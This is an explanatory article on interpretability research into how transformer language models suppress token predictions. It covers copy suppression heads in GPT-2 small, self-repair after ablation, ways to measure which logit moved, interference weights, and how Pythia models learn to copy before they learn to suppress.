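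They then added the directions of related tokens, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the score to 61%. In 57 of 6,000 test cases the predictions still changed substantially, and in 39 of those the head's main target was a capitalised word. The test therefore seems to miss a signal connected with names, but this does not show that the head has another function.

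*All's Fair in Love and Love* calls this the main limitation of the research. The team had long been convinced that the unembedding direction was the head's main input, because every earlier experiment had supported this. The QK test shows that the head would respond to a pure prediction of "love", but not that it mostly responds to such a vector in real text.

In the indirect object task, the name mover heads write a vector that makes head 10.7 attend to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues split this vector into a part along the unembedding direction of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part had slightly more influence on the head's preference for "Mary" over "John". Strengthening the part along the unembedding direction also increased the head's attention to "Mary", so both parts contribute.

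Nobody knows what the perpendicular part represents. On web text, it tended to matter in the same places as the unembedding direction, as one would expect if both indicate that the model is about to copy a token. The gap on the key side is smaller. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the tokens in the text to the vectors e(j), the head's attention to its main targets typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

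Because of these gaps, the theory also cannot predict how strongly the head will act in a given text, only which token it will suppress.

### Loss and calibration

Removing head 10.7's direct effect on the logits raises GPT-2 small's loss on web text by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Removing only its effect on later components raises the loss by 0.0016, so most of the head's benefit comes from direct suppression.

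The head's average effect combines large effects in both directions. It makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

As with hedging, a head that often makes predictions worse can still lower the average loss. In the "love" example, the earlier layers gave "love" a probability of 50%, and the head lowers the average loss if "love" comes next in fewer than 33% of such cases.

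McDougall and colleagues also measured the model's confidence directly. Most heads concentrate its predictions, but head 10.7 spreads them out more than any other head. Two other negative heads, 11.10 and 8.10, also spread them out.

Spreading probability out is helpful only if the model was too confident before. A model is well calibrated if, among the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out to be right. McDougall and colleagues condensed the deviation from this ideal into an overconfidence score, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for one that is always certain. Head 10.7 clearly lowers the score, while most other heads raise it. (One sentence in their appendix has the model becoming underconfident without the head, which contradicts this result and is probably a slip.)

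This partly confirms Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads hedge, but the hedging is selective. Head 10.7 lowers the logits of particular tokens that the model is about to copy, whereas an entropy neuron shrinks the differences between all the logits.

It is also possible that better calibration is a side effect and not the reason why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues discuss three possible reasons:

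- **Overconfidence.** The heads may form because hedging lowers the loss when the model is too confident.
- **Naive copying.** Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Early heads may learn to copy them too freely, and a later head may learn to correct this.
- **Shared vectors.** A negative head could remove the bias towards repeating the current token, which GPT-2 gets from using the same vectors for input and output.

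The function words that aren't suppressed are consistent with all three explanations. Their unembedding vectors are shorter than average, which may make the model less confident about them and also weakens the bias towards repeating them. Seeing "the" once hardly makes another "the" more likely, so there is little reason to copy it. The third explanation can't fully account for copy suppression, because Pythia has separate input and output vectors and still develops copy suppression heads, although weaker ones.

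The first two explanations overlap, since a head that copies too freely produces overconfident predictions. Both also fit Dahiya and Blondin's observation that copying was the first of these abilities to appear in Pythia.

One plausible reason the model suppresses copying, rather than just copying less, is that no copying head has access to the model's overall prediction. Several heads may each raise the prediction of "love" by a reasonable amount and together raise it too far. Head 10.7 is in the eleventh of twelve layers, where the residual stream already contains the sum of their contributions, so it can respond to the total.

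### The second negative head

Head 11.10, the other negative head in the indirect object circuit, also performs copy suppression, though to a lesser extent. It comes one layer after head 10.7, so its input already reflects that head's suppression. Once head 10.7 has weakened the prediction of "love", head 11.10 suppresses it less.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by keeping head 10.7's direct effect on the logits but removing its output from the input to all later components. Head 11.10 should then suppress a token that head 10.7 has already suppressed. The loss rose by 0.0016. When they restored the output to head 11.10 alone, the increase was only 0.0008, so excessive suppression by head 11.10 can account for up to half of the added loss. The KL divergence fell only from 0.0032 to 0.0030, which surprised them.

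An ordinary ablation of head 10.7 has the opposite result. The model still strongly predicts "love", so head 11.10 suppresses it more than usual and makes up for some of the lost suppression. Copy suppression can also offset the removal of copying heads, and it accounts for 39% of the self-repair when the name movers are ablated in the indirect object task.

### Why the same rule looks harmful in a narrow task

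In the indirect object task, the name movers copy "Mary", and the two negative heads respond as they would to any copied token. They attend back to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Copying "Mary" is always correct in this task, so suppressing it can only make the prediction worse.

If this account is correct, the negative heads should stop attending to "Mary" when the name movers stop predicting it. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on sentences about three different people. The difference between the attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" then averaged only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The negative heads rely on the name movers' prediction, so they don't need to identify the indirect object themselves.

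The rule might also explain why a negative head in GPT-2 medium helps with the task by lowering the score for "John". The head would do this if earlier layers in that model tended to copy "John", but no one has tested this.

Copy suppression also accounts for the anti-induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, an anti-induction head attends to the earlier "Obama" and makes the model less likely to predict it next. A copy suppression head would do this without recognising the repeated sequence, because an induction head already predicts "Obama" at that point.

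To test the connection, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on how much they lower the model's prediction of the indirect object in one task and of the next token in a repeated random sequence in the other. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked highest on each. The heads are unlikely to be using a separate mechanism for each task, because the random sequences have no grammar and the indirect object sentences repeat a name but not a whole sequence.

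The match isn't perfect. When they replaced the indirect object score with a measure of copy suppression on web text, they found some heads that did only one of the two, but none that suppressed in one setting and promoted in the other.

### Copy suppression in larger models

Copy suppression heads also occur in larger models, including a Pythia model with nearly seven billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues found them in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, but each head had a much smaller direct effect than in GPT-2 small. They suggest that models with more heads spread the suppression across them.

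On the indirect object task, Llama 2's heads didn't divide into positive and negative ones, so these models may solve it differently. None of the other heads examined fitted the rule as closely as head 10.7 when their outputs were compared with the unembedding directions. The detailed account therefore applies to one head in a small model from 2019, while the evidence for larger models covers only what their heads do, not how they do it.

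### What a narrow task can miss

Head 10.7 may also be unusual in having one main role. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied all 144 heads in GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into a few features from a large learned collection. For each head, they inspected the ten features it contributed to most. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits and completes web addresses.

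They also found copy suppression with this method. Some features in layer 10 are activated by earlier occurrences of a token and strongly lower that token's logit. Head 10.7 contributes most to these features. This is a different kind of evidence from the weight tests, although Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both studies.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an Anthropic tool for seeing what a head does across a wide range of texts. They applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from 2024, and concluded that a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Two heads that earlier research had studied in narrow settings illustrate this:

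- One head helps to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". These three behaviours appear to be unrelated.
- Another head picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activate it most contain such questions. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues.

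One general rule may explain the second head's part in several tasks, as with head 10.7. But Luger and colleagues couldn't state that rule precisely enough to check it against every example. The ablation of head 10.7 was possible only because its rule, "lower the predicted token you attend to", is specific enough to separate from everything else the head does.

A third head in Haiku 3.5 involves a different kind of suppression, in which it attends less to things that belong together. Given a list of countries followed by "Europe", it attends to Zambia, the only one that isn't European. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that each assign five cities to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

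The behaviour traces to the head's QK part. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average cosine is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. The QK part thus reverses the relation between a country and its cities. In head 10.7, by contrast, the QK part does the matching and the OV part does the reversing.

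The Haiku head therefore suppresses attention rather than logits. Attending less to Paris could lower the logit of "Paris" if the head copies what it attends to, or raise it if the head suppresses what it attends to. The experiments don't show which of these happens.

Even the rule for attention covers only part of what this head does. On ordinary text, some of the examples that activate it most don't involve places, and others contain places from a single region with no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

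## How can an experiment tell suppression from promotion?

An experimenter has to measure each token's logit relative to the other tokens' logits, and to separate what a component writes from how later components respond. Most standard measurements fail to do one or the other. Ablation can be especially misleading, because removing a component that promotes a token may also stop later components from suppressing it.

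### Which logit moved?

As the three-token example showed, the logit difference doesn't show which logit moved. The probability of "Mary" doesn't either, because it depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, and the loss shows only whether a component is useful on average. KL divergence measures only how much the prediction changes, so it can be used to find important components but not to tell promoters from suppressors.

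McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, instead track a single centred logit, measured from the average over all V tokens:

centred zᵢ = zᵢ − (1/V) Σⱼ zⱼ

Suppose that ablating a component lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3 to 2. With invented numbers, this could happen in at least four ways:

| Effect of the ablation | Mary | John | Vocabulary mean | Centred Mary | Centred John |
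|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before ablation) | 15 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| Lowers "Mary" by 1 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Raises "John" by 1 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| Raises "John" by 4 and all other tokens by 3 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Shrinks all centred logits by a third | 10.7 | 8.7 | 2 | 8.7 | 6.7 |

If the centred logit of "Mary" falls, the component had been promoting "Mary". If the centred logit of "John" rises, the component had been suppressing "John", even if the raw logits of both names rise. In the last row, the component had been making the whole prediction more confident. A third name that isn't in the sentence helps to identify this case, because its centred logit also shrinks, whereas it stays the same in the other three rows.

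The vocabulary mean gives equal weight to every token, however improbable. A neuron that lowers half of the vocabulary by 1 therefore raises the centred logits of the other half by 0.5. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, subtract an average weighted by the model's probabilities instead. For small changes, this gives the change in each token's log-probability:

Δ log pᵢ ≈ Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ Δzⱼ

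If "Mary" has a probability of 0.5 and its logit rises by 0.1, then relative to the probability-weighted average, "Mary" rises by 0.05 and every other token falls by 0.05. Relative to the vocabulary mean, "Mary" rises by 0.1 and the other tokens barely change. The vocabulary mean is therefore better for finding which logit moved, while the weighted average is better for finding which probabilities moved.

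### A test in four steps

To test whether a head suppresses "John", an experimenter can combine the tools from these studies:

1. **Record the starting point.** Run the intact model and note the centred logits of "Mary", "John" and a third name.
2. **Check the sign of the output.** Take the dot product of the head's output with u(John) and subtract the average over all tokens, with the normalisation scale fixed. A negative result means that the head writes against "John".
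3. **Ablate the head.** Replace its output, run the rest of the model and measure the three names again. If "John" rises and the other two stay put, the head had been suppressing "John".
4. **Separate the routes.** Replace the head's output only where it enters the final sum, with every other component held at its usual value. Then do the reverse, so that only later components receive the replacement.

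McGrath and colleagues call the result of step 3 the total effect, and the two results of step 4 the direct and indirect effects. For copy suppression head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the direct effect dominates. For the S-inhibition heads, which steer the attention of later heads, the indirect effect should dominate. When the indirect effect dominates, the experimenter should also check whether the later copying heads now attend more to "John" and less to "Mary", because that shift changes both logits.

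### When removing one head changes another

Steps 3 and 4 can disagree sharply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and that a copy suppression head responds to this prediction by subtracting 2:

| Intervention | Copying head | Suppressing head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Remove the copying head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the suppressing head | +3 | 0 | +3 |
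| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the copying head and freeze the suppressing head | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Removing the copying head lowers the logit by only 1, although the head had been adding 3. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect, which here is −1 − (−3) = 2. This repair occurs because the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, not because another component has taken over the copying. If we freeze the suppressing head at its usual output, removing the copying head lowers the logit by the full 3.

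A backup head could produce the same total. If a second copying head's contribution rose from 0 to +2 when the first was ablated, the logit would also fall by 1 and the self-repair would also be 2. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter has to measure what each later head contributes before and after the ablation. A head that goes from −2 to 0 has stopped suppressing the token, while one that goes from 0 to +2 has started promoting it.

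McDougall and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-2 small. They removed the three name movers from the indirect object task and recorded the contribution of every later component c to the logit difference, before (x) and after (y). Each component's share of the self-repair is then

share = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

By this measure, the two negative heads account for the 39% already mentioned. Backup heads also contribute, through a different mechanism. The weights show that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so without the name movers, they copy "Mary" more.

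The backup heads are ordinary copying heads that seem to copy less when the name has already been copied. Rushing and Nanda saw them copy names in other text, and in the indirect object task when the heads were given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This swap removes everything the layers in between have written, so it doesn't show which part of that output normally reduces their copying.

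Gong and colleagues measured how well the backup heads compensate when the three name movers are removed. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their usual outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

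To find backup heads without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. This method ranks a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The ranking did no better than chance when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

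The score measures the size of an effect, not its sign. A copy suppression head that loses its target should have a smaller effect and score below zero, so the method would find backups but miss heads that have stopped suppressing. The method was also much less accurate on other groups of heads. Its scores agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

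### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time and followed the centred logit of the model's top prediction. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often promoted the token more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the token's logit, also lowered it less.

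In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations in early layers, most of the response came from attention, but by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that had been suppressing the token. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

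Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, in models up to the size of Llama 7B. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly made up for the loss. The amount of this repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect. In the last MLP layer, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually lowered the correct token's logit before the head was removed, and lowered it less afterward. Which neurons contributed most depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

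Part of the effect doesn't involve any response from another component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number. If S is the normalisation scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, and no other component changes, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a token's logit, which is 15. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the head's effect appears less than half as large as it is. At the same ratio, a head that adds only 0.2 would look like a suppressor, because removing it would raise the logit by about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals when they replaced a head's output with zeros.

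They roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, and they recommend avoiding zero ablation and freezing the normalisation scale. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, freezing the scale made the backup heads easier to find, so normalisation can't explain that case of self-repair.

### Does the opposition exist before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation already oppose the removed signal in the intact model. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that the model responds to damage. A single ablation can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether a component switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to the change, so they varied the signal in steps.

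Their task was to judge statements as true or false, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. For each pair of matching true and false statements, they set such a neuron to a value v and expressed it as a dose:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

a is the neuron's usual activation on the statement, and m is the midpoint between its activations on the true and false versions. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the two versions, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the other version.

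Standard ablations also apply a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one. In both cases, later layers receive a signal that the statement is extremely false, rather than no signal.

Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution E of a later component was close to a straight line:

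E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two other doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

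This is good evidence for a gradual response, although many smooth functions look straight over a short range. The ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers picked components whose output weights relate to words for truth and falsehood.

A counterweight isn't necessarily a suppressor, either. A negative slope means only that a component contributes more to the right answer as the original signal weakens. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backup heads' contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68 when the name movers were removed, so they behaved like counterweights while promoting "Mary" throughout. A component is a suppressor only if its contribution at the normal dose, own + γ, is negative. Even a negative contribution is a difference between two sets of answers, so a centred logit is needed to see which set moved.

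Patrawala and colleagues found the corrections between adjacent layers without any ablation, which is separate evidence that opposition is part of normal processing. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the corrections can't explain the self-repair in its indirect object circuit.

### Any large disturbance can remove an answer

Changing random features inside a model can make its original answer disappear. So if an experimenter changes a particular set of features and the answer disappears, that alone doesn't show that those features control the answer.

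Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to replace one answer with another in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024. For instance, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should lead to "Austin", and they tried to make the model name a different capital. They used a transcoder, a separate network that breaks the output of the MLP layers into many features. They added the features for the original answer to the residual stream with a factor of −2 and those for the new answer with a factor of 20. As a control, they did the same with random features, matched in number and layer:

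| Topic | Chosen features: old answer gone | Chosen features: new answer appears | Random features: old answer gone | Random features: new answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Random features removed the old answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the chosen features on three of the four topics, but they almost never produced the new answer. After Birardi and Paulo tuned the strength and the choice of features, the chosen features produced the new capital in 72.8% of cases. Random features with tuned strength produced it in 0.7%.

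The asymmetry makes sense because a leading token stops leading as soon as any other token overtakes it, but a particular new answer must overtake every other token. Birardi and Paulo attribute the old answer's removal to the negative factor, which weakens a feature whatever it represents. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the random features amplified 20 times could also have pushed the old answer out.

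They also sorted the results by which logits had moved. With the chosen features for state capitals at the standard strength, the old answer's logit fell and the new answer's rose in only 8.9% of cases. The best selection of features raised this to 34.9%, but random features still reached 15.3% after tuning. Seeing this pattern in a single case is therefore weak evidence. A claim of suppression needs a random control of the same size, and the supposedly suppressed token should fall further than comparable tokens, such as other capitals.

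### Negative weights without a function

Weights can also be misleading. A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors overlap, and a neuron that promotes one token may have a small negative weight on an unrelated token. That negative weight could be a side effect with no function.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) tests for this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It expands the model into 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. All of them pass through a residual stream of 256 numbers, so training can't set each one independently. The researchers call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

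They give each connection two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much it changes the output, and helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. For a connection of strength w to a token's logit, the scores are

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p(1 − exp(−sw))) + sw·t]

where s is the activation of the source, p is the token's probability, and t is 1 if the token comes next and 0 otherwise.

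A weight of −1 with a source activation of 1 lowers a token's logit by 1. If the token has a probability of 0.2 with the weight in place, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.30 when another token comes next and lowers it by 0.70 when this token does. The weight therefore helps if the token comes next less than about 30% of the time. If the token's probability is one in a million, removing the same weight changes the loss by less than 0.000002 in nearly every case. The weight looks like suppression in both cases, but it usually has a noticeable effect on the loss only when the token is plausible.

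The study's clearest example of interference is a positive weight. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", and the little effect it has is harmful.

Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so a large weight does not guarantee that a connection has a function. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

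Ranking by effectiveness worked better than ranking by strength for every kind of connection except negative ones from features to logits. This may be because the formula uses the token's probability after the connection has changed it, and so underestimates strong suppression and overestimates strong promotion. If a weight of −5 reduces a probability from 0.5 to 0.007, the formula gives 0.08, but the KL divergence it approximates is 0.65. If a weight of +5 raises the probability from 0.007 to 0.5, the formula gives 3.1, but the KL divergence is 1.8.

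Some of the negative weights clearly have a function. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but it receives similar input through attention at line breaks and at other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature mostly inactive on those tokens. These weights suppress the feature directly, and suppress the line breaks it predicts only indirectly.

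Calculating helpfulness for every connection takes a lot of compute even in this tiny model, so the test doesn't yet scale to large ones. Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons do meet one of the test's conditions, since they act mostly on plausible tokens, where a negative weight affects the output most.

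## Does a model learn to copy before it learns to suppress?

Copying comes first in the three Pythia models where researchers have tracked both abilities. Early in training, attention heads copy the repeated name "John" in the indirect object task, while the head that will later suppress "John" has almost no effect. For a while, the models choose the correct name, "Mary", over "John" less than half the time. Researchers don't yet know why copying develops first.

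### The dip below chance

Dahiya and Blondin ran the task on checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and counted how often "Mary" had a higher logit than "John". All three models started near 50%, fell well below it and ended close to 100%. The lowest point, which they call the floor, came within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps:

| Model | Step at floor | Accuracy at floor | Logit difference at floor | Logit difference at end |
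|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.75 | 3.79 |
| 410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.70 | 3.09 |
| 1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.54 | 3.23 |

The models kept getting better at language in general. On a fixed sample of text from Pythia's training corpus, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

At the lowest point of the dip, neither name is a strong prediction. The 160M model's top choice was some other token on 98.7% of prompts, and the median rank was 7th for "John" and 13th for "Mary". The dip therefore means that the model prefers the wrong one of two fairly unlikely tokens.

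The drop in accuracy is robust, though. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine additional training runs of the 160M model, which varied the random seed, the data order or the initial weights, and averaged 27.7% at the floor. With new names and sentence patterns, it was 34.2%. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, accuracy at the floor was even lower, at 2.9% for the 160M model and 14.7% for each of the other two.

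### Where the wrong preference comes from

To find out which part of the sentence causes the problem, Dahiya and Blondin used activation patching on the residual stream at the second "John". They replaced it in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model with the stream from a sentence that has a third name there ("Mary and John … Alice gave a drink to"). They also tried random vectors of the same length, both there and at other positions. The logit difference changed as follows:

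| Position | Replacement | At floor | At end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | From the other sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John" | Random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John" | Random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary" | Random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first "John" | Random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

At its lowest point during training, the model would do better without the information at the second "John". By the end of training, it needs that information to get the answer right. No other position changes from harmful to helpful.

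Replacing the stream with random vectors helps as much as replacing it with the stream from the "Alice" sentence, so the early benefit comes from removing the original information, not from supplying another name. But replacing the whole stream doesn't show which information was harmful. It could be the name itself, the fact that the name is a repeat, or something else.

The logit of "John" seems to matter more than that of "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with a third name in the sentence itself improved the logit difference at its lowest point by 0.83. The logit of "John" fell by 0.68, while that of "Mary" rose by only 0.15.

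### The heads that copy the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the heads responsible. They replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement raised both the probability of "Mary" and the three-name margin, which also counts an absent third name as a rival. They then tested the same heads on different names and sentence patterns, so that the selection couldn't inflate the result.

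For this test, they replaced each selected head's output at the final "to" with its average over many sentences in which no name repeats. They averaged over many names because the output from a single sentence could have brought in a competing name, which would lower "John" for the wrong reason.

| Model at floor | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | Change in three-name margin (95% interval) |
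|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| 160M, separate run | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |

The separate run is a 160M model they trained themselves, with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip. The logit difference improved reliably in all four cases. The margin results are weaker. Two of the intervals include zero, so it is less certain in those two models that "Mary" also gained on names in general.

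In the official 160M model, the improvement roughly equals the deficit at the floor. In the 410M model, it is about 40% of the deficit, so other components must also favour "John" there.

To check whether almost any group of heads that attends to names would have had this effect, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 comparison groups from the same layers, matched for attention to the names, output size and direct effect on "John". In the official 160M model, replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference on these prompts by 1.09, while replacing any comparison group improved it by at most 0.06. In the separate run, the figures were 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best comparison group, so the selected heads stood out much less.

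These results don't prove that the heads copy, because they might raise the logit of "John" for some reason unrelated to reading the name. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin kept the text the same and replaced only the value vectors that the selected heads read at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. In the official 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The changes in the other models were smaller but in the same direction. These heads evidently promote whichever name they read at that position.

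The early mistake looks like ordinary copying rather than an extra bonus for repeated names. If the model gave such a bonus, two occurrences of "John" should raise the logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the 160M model they raised it by 1.05 less than that sum, and the other models showed the same pattern.

### The head that later suppresses "John"

In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced every head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. They picked head 8.9 in the 160M model, 12.12 in the 410M model and 11.0 in the 1B model. From the final "to", each of these heads attends to the second "John" and writes against the unembedding direction of "John". This direct suppression resembles what Merullo and colleagues saw in head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium.

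They then followed the same head back through training. In the 160M model:

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

When the model's performance is at its lowest, the head places less than 1% of its attention on the name that it will later suppress. A thousand training steps later, that share is 85% and performance has begun to recover. The effect on the logit takes longer to build up.

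The 410M model's head also becomes active just after the floor. Its attention rises from 0.062 to 0.722 by step 3,000, then falls to 0.336 by the end. The 1B model has measurements only at the floor (0.014) and at the end (0.527).

Replacing this head's output in the fully trained models lowers the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, in order of size. The models still prefer "Mary" 78%, 90% and 99% of the time. The head makes the preference much stronger, but the models usually choose correctly without it.

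It is less clear whether these are copy suppression heads in the strict sense, which would have to respond to a prediction of "John". Dahiya and Blondin found that the 160M head depends partly on the output of the first MLP layer. When they replaced that output with the output from a sentence without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68. None of this effect came directly from the MLP layer, so components in between must pass the information on. That information could be a prediction of "John" or a signal that "John" is a repeat.

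### Putting the finished head into the early model

Watching a head become active as accuracy recovers doesn't prove that it contributes to the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin therefore copied the finished head's weights into the same head at the floor and left every other weight in the early model unchanged. They measured the share of the improvement over training that this produced:

gap closed = (difference after transplant − difference at floor) / (difference at end − difference at floor)

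| Model | Logit difference after transplant | Accuracy after transplant | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | +0.849 | 68.7% | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410M | +1.876 | 89.3% | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1B | +0.984 | 81.0% | 40.5% | 5.9% |

A single head is enough to make all three early models prefer "Mary" on most prompts. Importing finished weights doesn't generally help, even with eight heads instead of one (last column).

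The transplanted head computes its attention from the early model's residual stream. That stream must therefore already contain much of the information the head needs to find and suppress "John", although the early model has no head that uses it.

The head at the floor also differs from the finished head in more than strength. In the 160M model, multiplying its output by 16 moved the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535.

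Recovery involves suppressing "John" and also getting better at choosing "Mary" in other ways. The transplant leaves a good part of the gap open, and some of the rest comes from promotion. In the 410M model, adding the finished weights of the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%. Ablations of the finished models also support this conclusion. Without its suppressing head, the finished 160M model still has a logit difference of 1.13 and keeps about 41% of its improvement since the floor. The 410M and 1B models keep 54% and 58%.

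These percentages measure only the model's preference between two names. Both names are so improbable at the floor that a transplant can reverse this preference with very little effect on how well the model predicts the next word.

### Other models and other tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found the same kind of reversal elsewhere, though with fewer tests. In each case below, they replaced an internal state with the one from a matched sentence, early in training and again at the end:

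| Model and task | State replaced | Early effect | Effect at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, IOI | Stream at the second "John" | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia 12B, IOI | Stream at the second "John" | +0.434 | −3.955 |
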